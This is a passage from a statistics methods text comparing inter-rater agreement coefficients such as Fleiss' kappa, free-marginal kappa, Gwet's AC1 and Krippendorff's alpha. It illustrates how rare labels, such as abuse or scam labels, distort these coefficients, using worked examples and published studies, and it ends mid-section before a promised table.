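Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha compute chance agreement as if raters drew their labels at random from all those in the batch. Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), argues that this overestimates chance agreement. In his account, raters guess on some items and know the answer on the rest, so two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing.

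The earlier example, in which raters know the right answer to a yes/no question 60% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, illustrates Gwet's target. Out of 100 pairs of labels, both raters know the answer in 36. At least one rater guesses in the other 64, and half of those, 32, match by luck. Gwet removes the lucky matches, which leaves 68 pairs, so the true reliability is 36/68, or 0.53. Free-marginal kappa is 0.36 for the same raters because it divides the 36 pairs by all 100. The two coefficients therefore differ in their target as well as in their chance term.

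The difficulty is that labels don't reveal who guessed. Gwet estimates the probability that at least one of two raters guessed from how even the label shares are. Guessing pushes the shares towards equality, so he reads equal shares as a sign of much guessing and very uneven shares as a sign of little. For a yes/no question with a share p of yes labels, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when every label is the same. Half of the pairs with a guess match by luck, so Pe is 2p(1 − p). For k categories the formula becomes

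Pe = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ)] / (k − 1)

In the lopsided set, the estimated probability of a guess is 4 × 10/12 × 2/12 = 0.556. Pe is half of that, 0.278, so AC1 is (0.667 − 0.278)/(1 − 0.278) = 0.54. In the balanced set, the estimated probability is 1, Pe is 0.5, and AC1 is 0.33.

For a yes/no question, the chance term of AC1 is one minus that of Fleiss' kappa, as Menzner and Leidner note. Here the terms are 0.278 for AC1 and 0.722 for Fleiss' kappa. As the labels become more lopsided, the chance term of Fleiss' kappa rises and that of AC1 falls by the same amount, which is why the two coefficients differ so much when a category is rare.

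Cheetham, a computer scientist, describes AC1 as the 1/k coefficient with its chance term scaled by how evenly the labels are spread across the categories. For the six invented comments, evenness is 0.82 on a scale where equal shares score 1. Multiplying that by 1/3 gives the Pe of 0.275 in the table.

The estimate of guessing is the weakest part of AC1. For the balanced set it is 1, which taken literally means that at least one rater in every pair guessed, although the raters were unanimous on half the items. Careful raters may also produce even shares, if the researcher has sampled the comments so that half are abusive. Gwet presents the estimate as an approximation, and his analysis shows that it works best when the shares are very uneven. In the example with coin-tossing raters, AC1 reaches the target of 0.53 only if nearly all comments have the same right answer. If half are abusive,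 AC1 is 0.36, the same as free-marginal kappa.

Zero also means something different for AC1 than for Fleiss' kappa. If two people click "not abusive" on 90% of comments without reading any, their expected Fleiss' kappa is 0, their free-marginal kappa is 0.64 and their AC1 is 0.78. Gwet's model assumes that guessers choose each category equally often, so this lopsided clicking raises AC1 as if the raters had read the comments.

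Unused categories affect AC1 because its formula includes k. If the lopsided set had offered a "can't tell" option that nobody chose, AC1 would rise from 0.54 to 0.61. The advice to settle the category count in advance therefore applies to AC1 too.

### Why the three kappa-type coefficients keep the same order

In the table, Fleiss' kappa is never above free-marginal kappa, and free-marginal kappa is never above AC1. This order always holds for complete labels in unordered categories, as long as all three use the same k. Researchers had often seen such orderings in practice before Warrens (2010) proved that Fleiss' kappa is a lower bound for free-marginal kappa. The inequality between free-marginal kappa and AC1 also has a short proof.

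If S is the sum of the squared label shares, the chance term is S for Fleiss' kappa, 1/k for free-marginal kappa and (1 − S)/(k − 1) for AC1. The AC1 term takes this form because the shares p add up to 1, so the sum of all p(1 − p) is 1 − S.

1. Take the difference between each share and 1/k, square it, and add up the squares. The result is S − 2/k + 1/k, or S − 1/k. A sum of squares can't be negative, so S is at least 1/k.
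2. It follows that (1 − S)/(k − 1) is at most (1 − 1/k)/(k − 1), which equals 1/k. The chance term of Fleiss' kappa is therefore at least 1/k, and that of AC1 is at most 1/k.
3. All three coefficients use the same Po and have the form 1 − (1 − Po)/(1 − Pe). Raising Pe makes the bottom of the fraction smaller, which makes the fraction larger and the coefficient lower.

So Fleiss' kappa ≤ free-marginal kappa ≤ AC1. The three are equal if the label shares are all 1/k, as in the balanced set. They are also equal if the raters agree perfectly, because the fraction is then 0 and each coefficient is 1. The exception is a batch in which every label is in the same category, where Fleiss' kappa is zero divided by zero and the other two are 1.

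The proof uses only the label shares and a common Po, so the ordering still holds when labels are missing if the program uses the same Po for all three coefficients. Gwet's results fit this. He got 0.761, 0.773 and 0.775 for Krippendorff's twelve units, and 0.470, 0.500 and 0.509 for the newspaper articles with the labels treated as unordered.

Alpha's place in this order varies. With complete data it is never below Fleiss' kappa, and in a small batch with nearly equal shares it can exceed all the others, as it does in the balanced set, where it is 0.39. In large complete batches it is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa and so has the same place in the order.

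The ordering is an easy way to catch errors. If a paper reports a Fleiss' kappa above the free-marginal kappa for the same labels, or an AC1 below it, something is wrong or missing from the description. There may be a typing error, the coefficients may come from different subsets of comments, or the software may have used a different k for each. For instance, AC1 computed with two categories on the balanced set is 0.33, but a free-marginal kappa that counts an unused third category is 0.50. The check also works on averages across languages or batches, provided that every average covers the same ones. Passing the check doesn't show that the figures are correct, and the check can't settle which chance term is right.

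Without weights, Fleiss' kappa is never higher than free-marginal kappa, but it can be when the coefficients are weighted by the distance between categories. Suppose half the labels on the severity scale are "none", half are "severe", and no labels are "mild". With squared distances scaled so that "none" and "severe" are 1 apart, the expected disagreement is 0.50 for Fleiss' kappa, which assumes raters draw from the label shares, and 0.33 for free-marginal kappa, which assumes they choose each category equally often. Fleiss' kappa is therefore higher.

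The table below gives the chance terms when no labels are missing and the categories are unordered, and the last column describes each coefficient's standard form. Klein's kappaetc command for the statistics program Stata extends all four coefficients to missing labels and ordered categories.

| Coefficient | Chance term (Pe) | What moves it, apart from Po | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-marginal kappa | 1/k | Number of categories | Unordered categories, same number of raters per item, raters may change |
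| Fleiss' kappa | Sum of squared label shares | Label shares: falls as they become more uneven | Unordered categories, same number of raters per item, raters may change |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Probability of drawing two matching labels without replacement | Label shares, as for Fleiss' kappa; number of labels in small batches; choice of distance | Unordered, ordered or numerical labels, any number of raters, missing labels |
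| Gwet's AC1 | (1 − sum of squared label shares)/(k − 1) | Label shares: rises as they become more uneven; number of categories | Unordered categories, same number of raters per item; AC2 for ordered ones |

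## What a rare label does to each coefficient

Fleiss' kappa, free-marginal kappa and AC1 always rank in the same order, but the gaps between them depend on how unevenly the labels are split across categories. In the table below, observed agreement on a yes/no question stays at 0.90 and only the share of "abusive" labels changes.

| Labels that say "abusive" | Pairs who both said "abusive" | Fleiss' kappa | Free-marginal kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
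|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In every row, nine pairs in ten match. Fleiss' kappa falls from 0.80 to just below zero, free-marginal kappa stays the same, and AC1 rises. In the bottom row, no pair matched on "abusive", so every match is a pair in which both raters thought the comment harmless.

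Researchers call this high agreement with low kappa, after two 1990 articles by Feinstein and Cicchetti about Cohen's kappa. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, restates their complaint as two paradoxes. The first is the fall in the table, and the second is that Cohen's kappa can be higher when two raters use a category at different rates than when they use it equally often. Only the first affects Fleiss' kappa, which pools the raters' label shares and so has no term for rater bias.

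Xie's algebra for two raters shows how closely the coefficients are related. Let d be the difference between the two label shares, for example 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With pooled shares and any number of raters, the formulas become

Fleiss' kappa = (free-marginal kappa − d²) / (1 − d²)

AC1 = (free-marginal kappa + d²) / (1 + d²)

At 10% abusive labels, d² is 0.64, which gives 0.16/0.36 = 0.44 for Fleiss' kappa and 1.44/1.64 = 0.88 for AC1.

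### Two batches of 1,000 comments

Suppose three raters label two batches of 1,000 comments as abusive or not abusive. Their "abusive" votes tend to fall on the same comments in the clustered batch and mostly on different ones in the scattered batch.

| Raters who said "abusive" | Clustered batch: comments | Scattered batch: comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 950 |
| One | 20 | 40 |
| Two | 20 | 8 |
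| All three | 20 | 2 |

A unanimous comment has an agreement of 1 and a split one has 1/3. Observed agreement is therefore (960 + 40/3)/1,000 = 0.973 in the clustered batch and (952 + 48/3)/1,000 = 0.968 in the scattered batch. The last column of the next table gives the values to expect if raters labeled comments "abusive" at random, at the same rate as in the scattered batch.

| Measure | Clustered batch | Scattered batch | Random votes |
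|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that say "abusive" | 4.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Observed agreement | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.960 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Specific agreement on "abusive" | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Specific agreement on "not abusive" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Specific agreement is the probability that a second rater chooses a category, given that a first rater chose it. For "abusive", it is two in three in the clustered batch and less than one in four in the scattered batch.

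This collapse lowers free-marginal kappa by only 0.01 and AC1 by even less, but it lowers Fleiss' kappa by 0.44. Random votes would get a free-marginal kappa of 0.92, so a researcher who accepts any batch above 0.67, or above 0.80, would accept raters who had not read the comments.

A majority vote marks 40 comments as abusive in the clustered batch, and the raters were unanimous on half of them. In the scattered batch it marks ten, two of them unanimous, and leaves out another 40 that one rater thought abusive. A classifier trained on the scattered batch has very few examples of abuse, and most of them are disputed.

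### Specific agreement and how to compute it

Specific agreement comes from a single column of the count table:

specific agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [(m − 1)(n₁ + n₂ + …)]

Here m is the number of raters per item, n₁ is the number who chose the category for item 1, and so on. For "abusive" in the clustered batch, the 20 comments with two votes add 2 × 1 each to the numerator and the 20 with three votes add 3 × 2 each, which makes 160. The denominator is 2 × 120 = 240. A comment with one vote adds nothing to the numerator because no other rater agreed, but its vote still counts in the denominator.

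With two raters the formula reduces to 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of items both raters put in the category, b is the number only the first put there, and c is the number only the second did. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, trace the measure to a 1945 paper by Dice and credit Cicchetti and Feinstein with reviving it in medicine. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula the F1 score.

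De Vet and colleagues give two example tables in which two rheumatologists judge whether joint damage has worsened in 46 pairs of X-rays. The counts are made up to resemble a published study. In both tables the doctors agree on 38 of the 46 pairs, or 0.83. When they know which X-ray came first, they see worsening in 80% of cases and Cohen's kappa is 0.45. When they don't, they see it in 37% and kappa is 0.63. Specific agreement is how often one doctor matches the other's verdict, calculated separately for "worse" and "not worse". It is 89% for "worse" and 56% for "not worse" when the doctors know the order, and 76% and 86% when they don't. De Vet and colleagues argue that a doctor wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis, whereas kappa measures how well the raters tell apart the patients in a particular sample.

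Observed agreement is the average of the specific agreements, weighted by label share. In the clustered batch, that is 0.04 × 0.667 + 0.96 × 0.986 = 0.973, so agreement on abuse gets 4% of the weight. Free-marginal kappa rescales observed agreement, so it uses the same weights.

For a yes/no question, Fleiss' kappa is related to specific agreement by

Fleiss' kappa = (specific agreement − p) / (1 − p)

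where p is the share of labels in the category. The p in this formula is the chance that a random vote backs up an "abusive" label. When p is small, the two numbers almost coincide, as the batches show (0.65 and 0.67, 0.21 and 0.23). A reader who has only a Fleiss' kappa and the label share can therefore work out specific agreement as kappa + p(1 − kappa).

Specific agreement has no correction for chance, so the value for the more common category is nearly always high. The 0.98 for "not abusive" in the scattered batch is what random votes would give. It is best to report specific agreement for each category with the number of labels it is based on, alongside the chosen overall coefficient. The 0.23 is based on 62 labels. *Statistical inference for agreement between multiple raters on a binary scale* gives two ways to compute confidence intervals for more than two raters.

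With three or more categories, a researcher can compare one category with all the others combined or with just one other. The R function *agreement* does both. For abuse labels, researchers often want to compare "hateful" with "abusive".

### The same raters on a random sample and a targeted one

Specific agreement also falls when a category becomes rarer, even if raters' error rates stay the same. Suppose each rater catches 80% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. In a targeted sample of 1,000 comments, 200 of them abusive, a rater flags about 160 abusive comments and 8 harmless ones. In a random sample of 1,000 with three abusive comments, the same rater flags two or three abusive comments and about ten harmless ones. Most flags are then false alarms, which different raters usually raise on different comments.

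| Measure | 20% of comments abusive | 0.3% of comments abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Specific agreement on "abusive" | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Free-marginal kappa stays the same only if observed agreement stays the same. Here it rises in the random sample, which has more harmless comments, because these raters find harmless comments easier to label. Neither coefficient measures the raters' skill separately from the comments they label, and a comparison between a random and a targeted sample will mislead in opposite directions depending on which coefficient the researcher reports.

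### Scams, adult content and hate on Twitter

In Tonneau and colleagues' study, the scam labels had raw agreement above 97% and an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. The same raters also marked adult content on 300,000 of the tweets. Raw agreement was again above 97%, but Fleiss' kappa was much higher.

| Sample (25,000 tweets each) | Fleiss' kappa, scam | Fleiss' kappa, adult content |
|---|---|---|
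| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Indonesian | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Average of all eight languages | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Free-marginal kappa would be above 0.94 for both kinds of label, so it would not show that scam labels are much less consistent than adult-content labels. For scams, agreement above 97% with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 implies that fewer than about 2% of labels were "scam". Specific agreement must then be roughly 0.25 to 0.27, meaning that a second rater agreed with about one scam label in four. The same calculation gives a little over 0.7 for adult content. These figures are rough because they treat the averages as if they came from one typical language.

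Tonneau and colleagues attribute the gap to scams being rare and harder to label consistently. One of their main findings is that Twitter removed scam tweets far more often than hateful ones, and about 29 percentage points more often than neutral ones. To test whether inconsistent labeling affected their results, they repeated the analysis with looser and stricter definitions of a scam, from tweets that one rater had flagged to tweets that all three had, and the difference stayed large. This is a sensible way to use a label with poor specific agreement, and a single coefficient could not have replaced this check.

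Hate is an even rarer category in these data, and the overall Fleiss' kappa can hide poor agreement on it. The overall value for hate, offensive and neutral is 0.50. With more than two categories, Fleiss' kappa is a weighted average of the yes/no kappas for each category, and the weight of a category with label share p is proportional to p(1 − p). Suppose that 0.3% of labels were "hate", about the share of hateful tweets in the random samples, and 10% were "offensive". Hate would then have less than 2% of the weight, so changing its kappa from 0 to 1 would move the overall figure by less than 0.02. The 0.50 mostly measures agreement on whether a tweet is offensive or neutral.

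### A kappa of exactly zero

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and had a language model label and summarise them. Two researchers then marked samples of the model's labels and summaries as right or wrong. Since the model was usually right, "wrong" was the rare category. Cohen's kappa was 0.000 on three of the features they checked.

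Their explanation is that one researcher approved everything. If one rater always says "right" and the other says it 12 times out of 14, they match on 12 of the 14 posts. Cohen's chance agreement for such a pair is also 12/14, so kappa is zero. Xie points out that this happens whenever one rater gives every item the same label, whatever the level of agreement. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, an observer who always answers "no" matches on 80% of cases with one who answers "no" 80% of the time, which shows why a kappa of zero can be fair.

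Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report a similar case in which three raters classified 57 clinical trials by whether they assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. The table compares some of these results. The published figures determine the underlying counts, so specific agreement on the rarer label can be added.

| What the raters judged | Items | Raters | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Specific agreement on the rarer label |
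|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model's severity label right? | 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Is its label for who was harmed right? | 14 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Is its summary factual? | 100 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Is its summary complete? | 100 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Did the trial assign individuals or communities? | 57 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

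We can learn very little from the rows with 8 and 14 items, since one or two different answers would change any of the coefficients. The rows with 100 items are more informative. One researcher marked seven summaries as not factual and the other marked five, with two in common. On completeness, the counts were six and three, with one in common.

Rowe and colleagues conclude from observed agreement and AC1 that reliability was consistently strong. This is reasonable for the good summaries, but it is weaker support for the error rate, because the two researchers mostly objected to different summaries. After discussion they agreed that seven summaries were not factual, but at most two of those had been flagged by both researchers beforehand.

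Zec and colleagues go further and recommend always using AC1. In their data, one evaluator classified four trials as assigning communities, another six and the third none, and only one trial got the label twice. The AC1 of 0.88 reflects how often the evaluators matched, but anyone who wanted a list of the community trials would find that the evaluators hardly agreed on which ones belonged. For this question, they report an observed agreement of 0.842, the share of trials on which all three evaluators matched. Agreement is 0.895 when counted by pairs.

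### Three coefficients side by side in the Wikidata study

*Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) reports free-marginal kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha together, which crowd studies seldom do. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, a free database in which each fact should point to a source. Five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each source, including whether the page supported the fact and what kind of author it had. Amaral and colleagues added free-marginal kappa because they expected lopsided labels to lower Fleiss' kappa.

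| Question | Commonest final answer | Fleiss' kappa | Free-marginal kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the page support the fact? (all six languages) | Yes, 92% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| What kind of author? (Dutch) | Organisation, 95% | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| What kind of author? (Japanese) | Organisation, 54% | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

On the author question, Dutch ranks first among the six languages by free-marginal kappa but fourth by Fleiss' kappa, which ranks Japanese first. Japanese sources split fairly evenly between organisations and collectives such as Wikipedia, so the Japanese workers had to distinguish between the two, while Dutch workers could answer "organisation" nearly every time.

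For the yes/no question on whether the page supports the fact, a free-marginal kappa of 0.75 means that 87% of pairs of answers matched. Combining this with Fleiss' kappa or alpha gives a specific agreement on "no" of about 0.6, so when one worker answered "no", another worker did too about 60% of the time.

Some of the published figures look inconsistent, though. Fleiss' kappa is 0.38 and alpha is 0.60, a gap too wide for the small-sample correction to explain with five labels for each of several hundred sources. If there were four possible answers, the free-marginal kappa of 0.95 and the final label shares would imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.6, which fits the alpha. The 0.38 may come from a different subset or from averaging over small batches. For the detailed type of publisher in Japanese, Fleiss' kappa is 0.755 and free-marginal kappa is 0.417, which is impossible for the same unordered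 labels. The same value to six digits, 0.755068, is also listed as a free-marginal kappa for Swedish, so it was probably copied by mistake.

### Simulations with known agreement

Nobody knows the true level of agreement among raters in real data, so some statisticians have simulated raters whose closeness they control. Quarfoot and Levine did this after finding large gaps between coefficients in their ratings of geometry problems. Each run had eight raters and 100 items. They drew one rater's scores from one of six distributions, ranging from scores piled up at both ends of the scale to scores bunched near one end. They drew the other raters' scores around that rater's score, using six patterns that ranged from close agreement to pure chance. They ran each combination 500 times, for scales of 4 to 11 steps, and measured disagreement by the squared distance between scores.

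A coefficient counted as robust if it stayed about the same when only the distribution of scores changed. For a given pattern of agreement on the nine-step scale, Fleiss' kappa varied by 0.35 to 0.65 as the distribution changed. Under one pattern of strong agreement, alpha was 0.94 when scores were at the extremes and 0.43 when they were heavily skewed. A Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 could come from any of the five patterns with real agreement. AC2, the weighted form of AC1, varied by only 0.05 to 0.13, and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which is free-marginal kappa with weights, behaved almost the same way.

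When the other raters ignored the item, the order reversed. Fleiss' kappa and alpha stayed close to zero, while Brennan–Prediger ranged from −0.09 to 0.09. This was also a mild test of free-marginal kappa, because the simulated guessers chose every step of the scale equally often, as its chance model assumes. Guessers who all favoured "not abusive" would have raised it much further. The simulation shows that free-marginal kappa is stable when raters read the items, but it doesn't test careless labelling that favours "not abusive", which researchers have most reason to fear in abuse data.

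Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022), in *An Empirical Comparative Assessment of Inter-Rater Agreement of Binary Outcomes*, used yes/no labels, which are closer to abuse labelling. In one simulation, two raters matched on 80 of 100 items and split the 20 mismatches evenly. Across all the ways of dividing the 80 matches between "yes" and "no", Cohen's kappa averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and AC1 averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They didn't test free-marginal kappa, but it would have been 0.60 every time. When all 80 matches are "no", Cohen's kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

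Their other main simulation compared the variance of the coefficients. They simulated two to five raters labelling 20, 50, 300 or 500 items, with 1,000 repetitions, by drawing correlated scores and converting them to yes or no at a cut-off. When both answers were equally common, Fleiss' kappa, two relatives of Cohen's kappa and AC1 had practically the same variance. When the cut-off left about 31% of labels in one category, AC1 had a clearly lower variance, so they recommend it.

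AC1's lower variance is less of an advantage than it looks. Konstantinidis and colleagues computed the variance across the full range of correlations, from unrelated raters to identical ones, so it includes real differences between bad and good raters as well as sampling noise. They also found that in the uneven case AC1 was 0.256 + 0.744 × Fleiss' kappa. The two formulas give the same line when 31% of labels are in one category. AC1 therefore compresses the range between random and perfect labelling to about three quarters of its length on Fleiss' kappa, which shrinks both the noise and the differences worth detecting.

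At the label shares of abuse data, AC1 and free-marginal kappa are compressed into a much narrower range. With 4% of labels in the rare category, as in the clustered batch, AC1 is 0.917 + 0.083 × Fleiss' kappa and free-marginal kappa is 0.846 + 0.154 × Fleiss' kappa. A change of 0.01 in free-marginal kappa corresponds to a change of about 0.065 in Fleiss' kappa, so rounding free-marginal kappa to two decimals discards much of its information about agreement on abuse.

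## Choosing a coefficient when raters may use the categories freely

When abuse is rare, raters who vote at random can reach a free-marginal kappa above 0.9. There is still a serious argument for using the coefficient on crowd labels, based on what raters know before they begin.

### The case for a 1/k baseline

Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger made the argument for two raters in 1981, and Randolph extended it to any number. Its first premise is that the chance model should match the constraints on the raters. Brennan and Prediger call label shares "fixed" when raters know beforehand how many items belong in each category, and "free" when they don't.

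Suppose a manager tells two moderators to choose exactly ten of 100 comments for removal. If both choose at random, they will match on 82 comments on average, and they can't match on fewer than 80. The quota guarantees most of that agreement, so it makes sense to subtract the chance agreement computed from the label shares, 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

The second premise is that crowd raters have no quota, so a worker may call every comment abusive, or none. If several workers each label about 10% of comments abusive, those shares result from their judgement, and subtracting 0.82 for chance agreement treats part of that judgement as luck. Brennan and Prediger also objected to the second paradox of Cohen's kappa, that it can be higher when two raters' shares differ. If observed agreement (Po) is 0.70, kappa is 0.40 for two raters who each say yes half the time and 0.45 for a pair who say yes 65% and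 35% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is 0.40 for both pairs, but it still subtracts more for chance when raters judge that most comments belong in one category.

The third premise connects "no quota" to 1/k. If nothing pushes raters towards a category, a rater who ignores the comments has no reason to prefer one category to another. In a 1972 article on ratings of counselling sessions, Lawlis and Lu gave a related reason: a rater who doesn't understand the scale would pick from it at random.

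The first two premises fit crowd work fairly well, but not perfectly. Workers who have read a few hundred comments know that most are harmless, and they are sometimes told so in the instructions. This knowledge doesn't impose a quota, but it makes the task somewhat closer to one with fixed category shares.

The third premise is much weaker. Raters who may pick any category need not pick them all equally often. A confused rater is also usually unsure about only some of the categories. Suppose all raters recognise neutral comments, which make up 60% of a batch, but choose between "hateful" and "abusive" at random, with equal probability, for the rest. Po is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, free-marginal kappa is 0.70 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.64. Neither kappa looks alarming, although the raters are not distinguishing hate from abuse at all.

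### Which coefficient assumes equal categories

Papers give conflicting accounts of how the two kinds of kappa differ. Some say free-marginal kappa makes no assumption about how labels are distributed. Others say that it assumes an even distribution, or that Fleiss' kappa does.

The names are easy to confuse because "free" describes the raters, not the formula. Free-marginal kappa calculates chance agreement by assuming that all categories are equally likely, while Fleiss' kappa, which Randolph calls "fixed-marginal", and Krippendorff's alpha use the category shares in the data. Deleting half of the neutral comments from a batch therefore changes the chance agreement of Fleiss' kappa but not that of free-marginal kappa.

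Free-marginal kappa assumes that imaginary raters who ignore the comments would choose each category equally often. It doesn't require the real labels to be evenly spread, so it can still be used on a batch with 96% neutral labels. The assumption is reasonable if real raters who aren't reading, or can't decide, would choose each category equally often.

### What unsure raters do

The earlier model of clear and unclear comments makes this question precise if its guessers may have a habit, such as choosing "not abusive" three times out of four. If Q is the probability that two people with this habit match, the share of clear comments is

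c = (Po − Q) / (1 − Q)

If unsure raters choose each category with equal probability, Q is 1/k and c is free-marginal kappa. If they choose categories in the same proportions as all the labels combined, c is Fleiss' kappa. Maxwell's 1977 article contains both versions for two raters and a yes/no question. Under this model, the choice between the two coefficients therefore depends on how raters choose when they don't know the answer.

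The table shows how much the habit matters when observed agreement is 0.90 and 10% of the labels are "abusive".

| How often unsure raters say "not abusive" | Share of clear comments (c) |
|---|---|
| 50% (free-marginal kappa) | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.61 |
| 90% (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.44 |

Q is lowest when all categories have equal odds. Free-marginal kappa is therefore the highest share of clear comments that this model allows, and any leaning towards one category puts the true share below it. The gap is small for a moderate leaning and large for a strong one.

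The data can also rule out the assumption that raters guess with equal odds on unclear comments. A second rater always agrees with the first on clear comments, and agrees half the time on comments where both choose between two labels at random. Under this assumption, specific agreement on "abusive" must be at least one half, or at least 1/k with k categories. The Twitter scam labels, where a second rater agreed with about one label in four, fail this check, as does the scattered batch of 1,000 comments, at 0.23. The clustered batch passes at 0.67, though passing doesn't prove that raters guess with equal odds. Failing shows that the clear-comments reading of free-marginal kappa is wrong for that batch, although a model in which each rater independently knows or guesses could still fit.

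### Raters who never read the comments

William Scott and Klaus Krippendorff held that chance agreement should follow the proportions in which raters actually use the categories. On this view, a coefficient should be zero when the labels are unrelated to the comments. A simple test is a group of raters who mark 5% of comments as abusive at random, without reading them. Two of these raters would match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the comments on average. The table compares this group with three other invented groups.

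| Raters | Po | Fleiss' kappa | Free-marginal kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 5% as abusive at random | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Choose neutral, abusive or hateful at random, 90%, 8% and 2% of the time | 0.82 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Half never read and always say "not abusive"; half read and are always right (10% of comments are abusive) | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Read carefully, match on 85% of a batch that is half abusive | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

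Free-marginal kappa and AC1 give every group that includes raters who don't read a higher score than the careful readers. Only Fleiss' kappa gives the careful readers the highest score.

A researcher can run the same test on real labels by shuffling them at random among the comments and recomputing the coefficient. Fleiss' kappa drops to about zero. Free-marginal kappa drops to (k × S − 1)/(k − 1), where S is the sum of the squared label shares. This floor is the score expected if raters assigned labels in the same proportions without reading the comments. For the six invented comments with three categories, it is 0.18, far below the actual 0.67. For the scattered batch, it is 0.92, barely below the actual 0.94. A paper that reports free-marginal kappa can print the floor next to it to show how much of the score depends on the raters having read the comments. Fleiss' kappa equals free-marginal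 kappa minus the floor, divided by 1 minus the floor.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make a similar case against AC1 for two raters and a yes/no question. They point out that observed agreement means little without the label shares, because two raters who each flag 15% of items can't disagree on more than 30%. They argue that the observed agreement needed to reach a given coefficient value should therefore rise as the shares become more uneven, whereas with AC1 it falls. They trace this to what Gwet calls chance agreement, which for raters with equal shares is the probability that two independent raters disagree. If such raters ignore the items, AC1 equals 2 − 1/Po, where Po is observed agreement, so AC1 approaches 1 as Po does.

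Their worst case is equivalent to the simulated pair described earlier, who agreed on 80 of 100 items and labeled all 80 "no". Such raters disagree as often as possible given how often each one uses each label, yet their AC1 is 0.76.

Vach and Gerke also dispute Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias against a true value that he had defined within the guessing model behind AC1, so AC1 naturally came closer to it. They conclude that nobody should apply kappa's usual verbal scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", to AC1, or average the two coefficients in one meta-analysis. The warning about the verbal scale applies equally to free-marginal kappa, which also gives high scores to raters who ignore lopsided items. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale.

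This argument is partly circular, because requiring zero to mean "no association between the raters" favors Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas by definition. A supporter of AC1 or free-marginal kappa needn't accept that requirement. But anyone who reports free-marginal kappa for abuse labels should be able to explain why it doesn't matter in their case that people who read nothing can score 0.81.

### Do real raters guess like this?

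The usual reply is that this doesn't matter because hardly any raters label comments at a plausible rate without reading them. Someone who skips the reading can't know that 5% is plausible. Most raters try to answer properly and guess only when a comment is hard.

The reply is sound for the random 5%. It is weaker for the third group in the table, because clicking "not abusive" every time takes no knowledge and little effort, and is right about most comments. Free-marginal kappa will still be 0.90 even if half the pool does this.

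Xinshu Zhao, a communication researcher in Macau, and colleagues have developed the reply into a general criticism of chance correction. They argue that the standard formula (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe) describes raters who guess deliberately and as much as possible, as if two raters drew marbles before each item, guessed whenever the colours matched and answered honestly only when they didn't. Real raters, in their account, guess reluctantly, and how much they guess depends on the difficulty of the task. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment to test this, in which the researchers knew the right answers.

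More than 300 people from 53 cities in Asia, Europe and North America looked at bars on a screen and judged their lengths. The researchers varied three things:

- the number of bars to choose from (two, four, six or eight);
- the difference between the two longest bars, from one pixel to eight;
- how often the same answer was right (50%, 75% or 99% of the time).

The researchers assembled 384 rating sessions from 9,950 pairs of answers, each session with 100 items and two raters. The extra bars were so short that raters almost never chose them, so raters who guessed were in effect choosing between two options.

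Two people who guess between two bars agree on the wrong bar as often as they agree on the right one. The researchers therefore doubled the rate of wrong agreement to get true chance agreement, and subtracted that from observed agreement to get true reliability, which averaged 0.555. They compared true reliability with seven measures. One of these, Perreault and Leigh's Ir, is the square root of free-marginal kappa, or zero if kappa is negative. The table lists Bennett's S and Scott's pi under the names of their many-rater forms.

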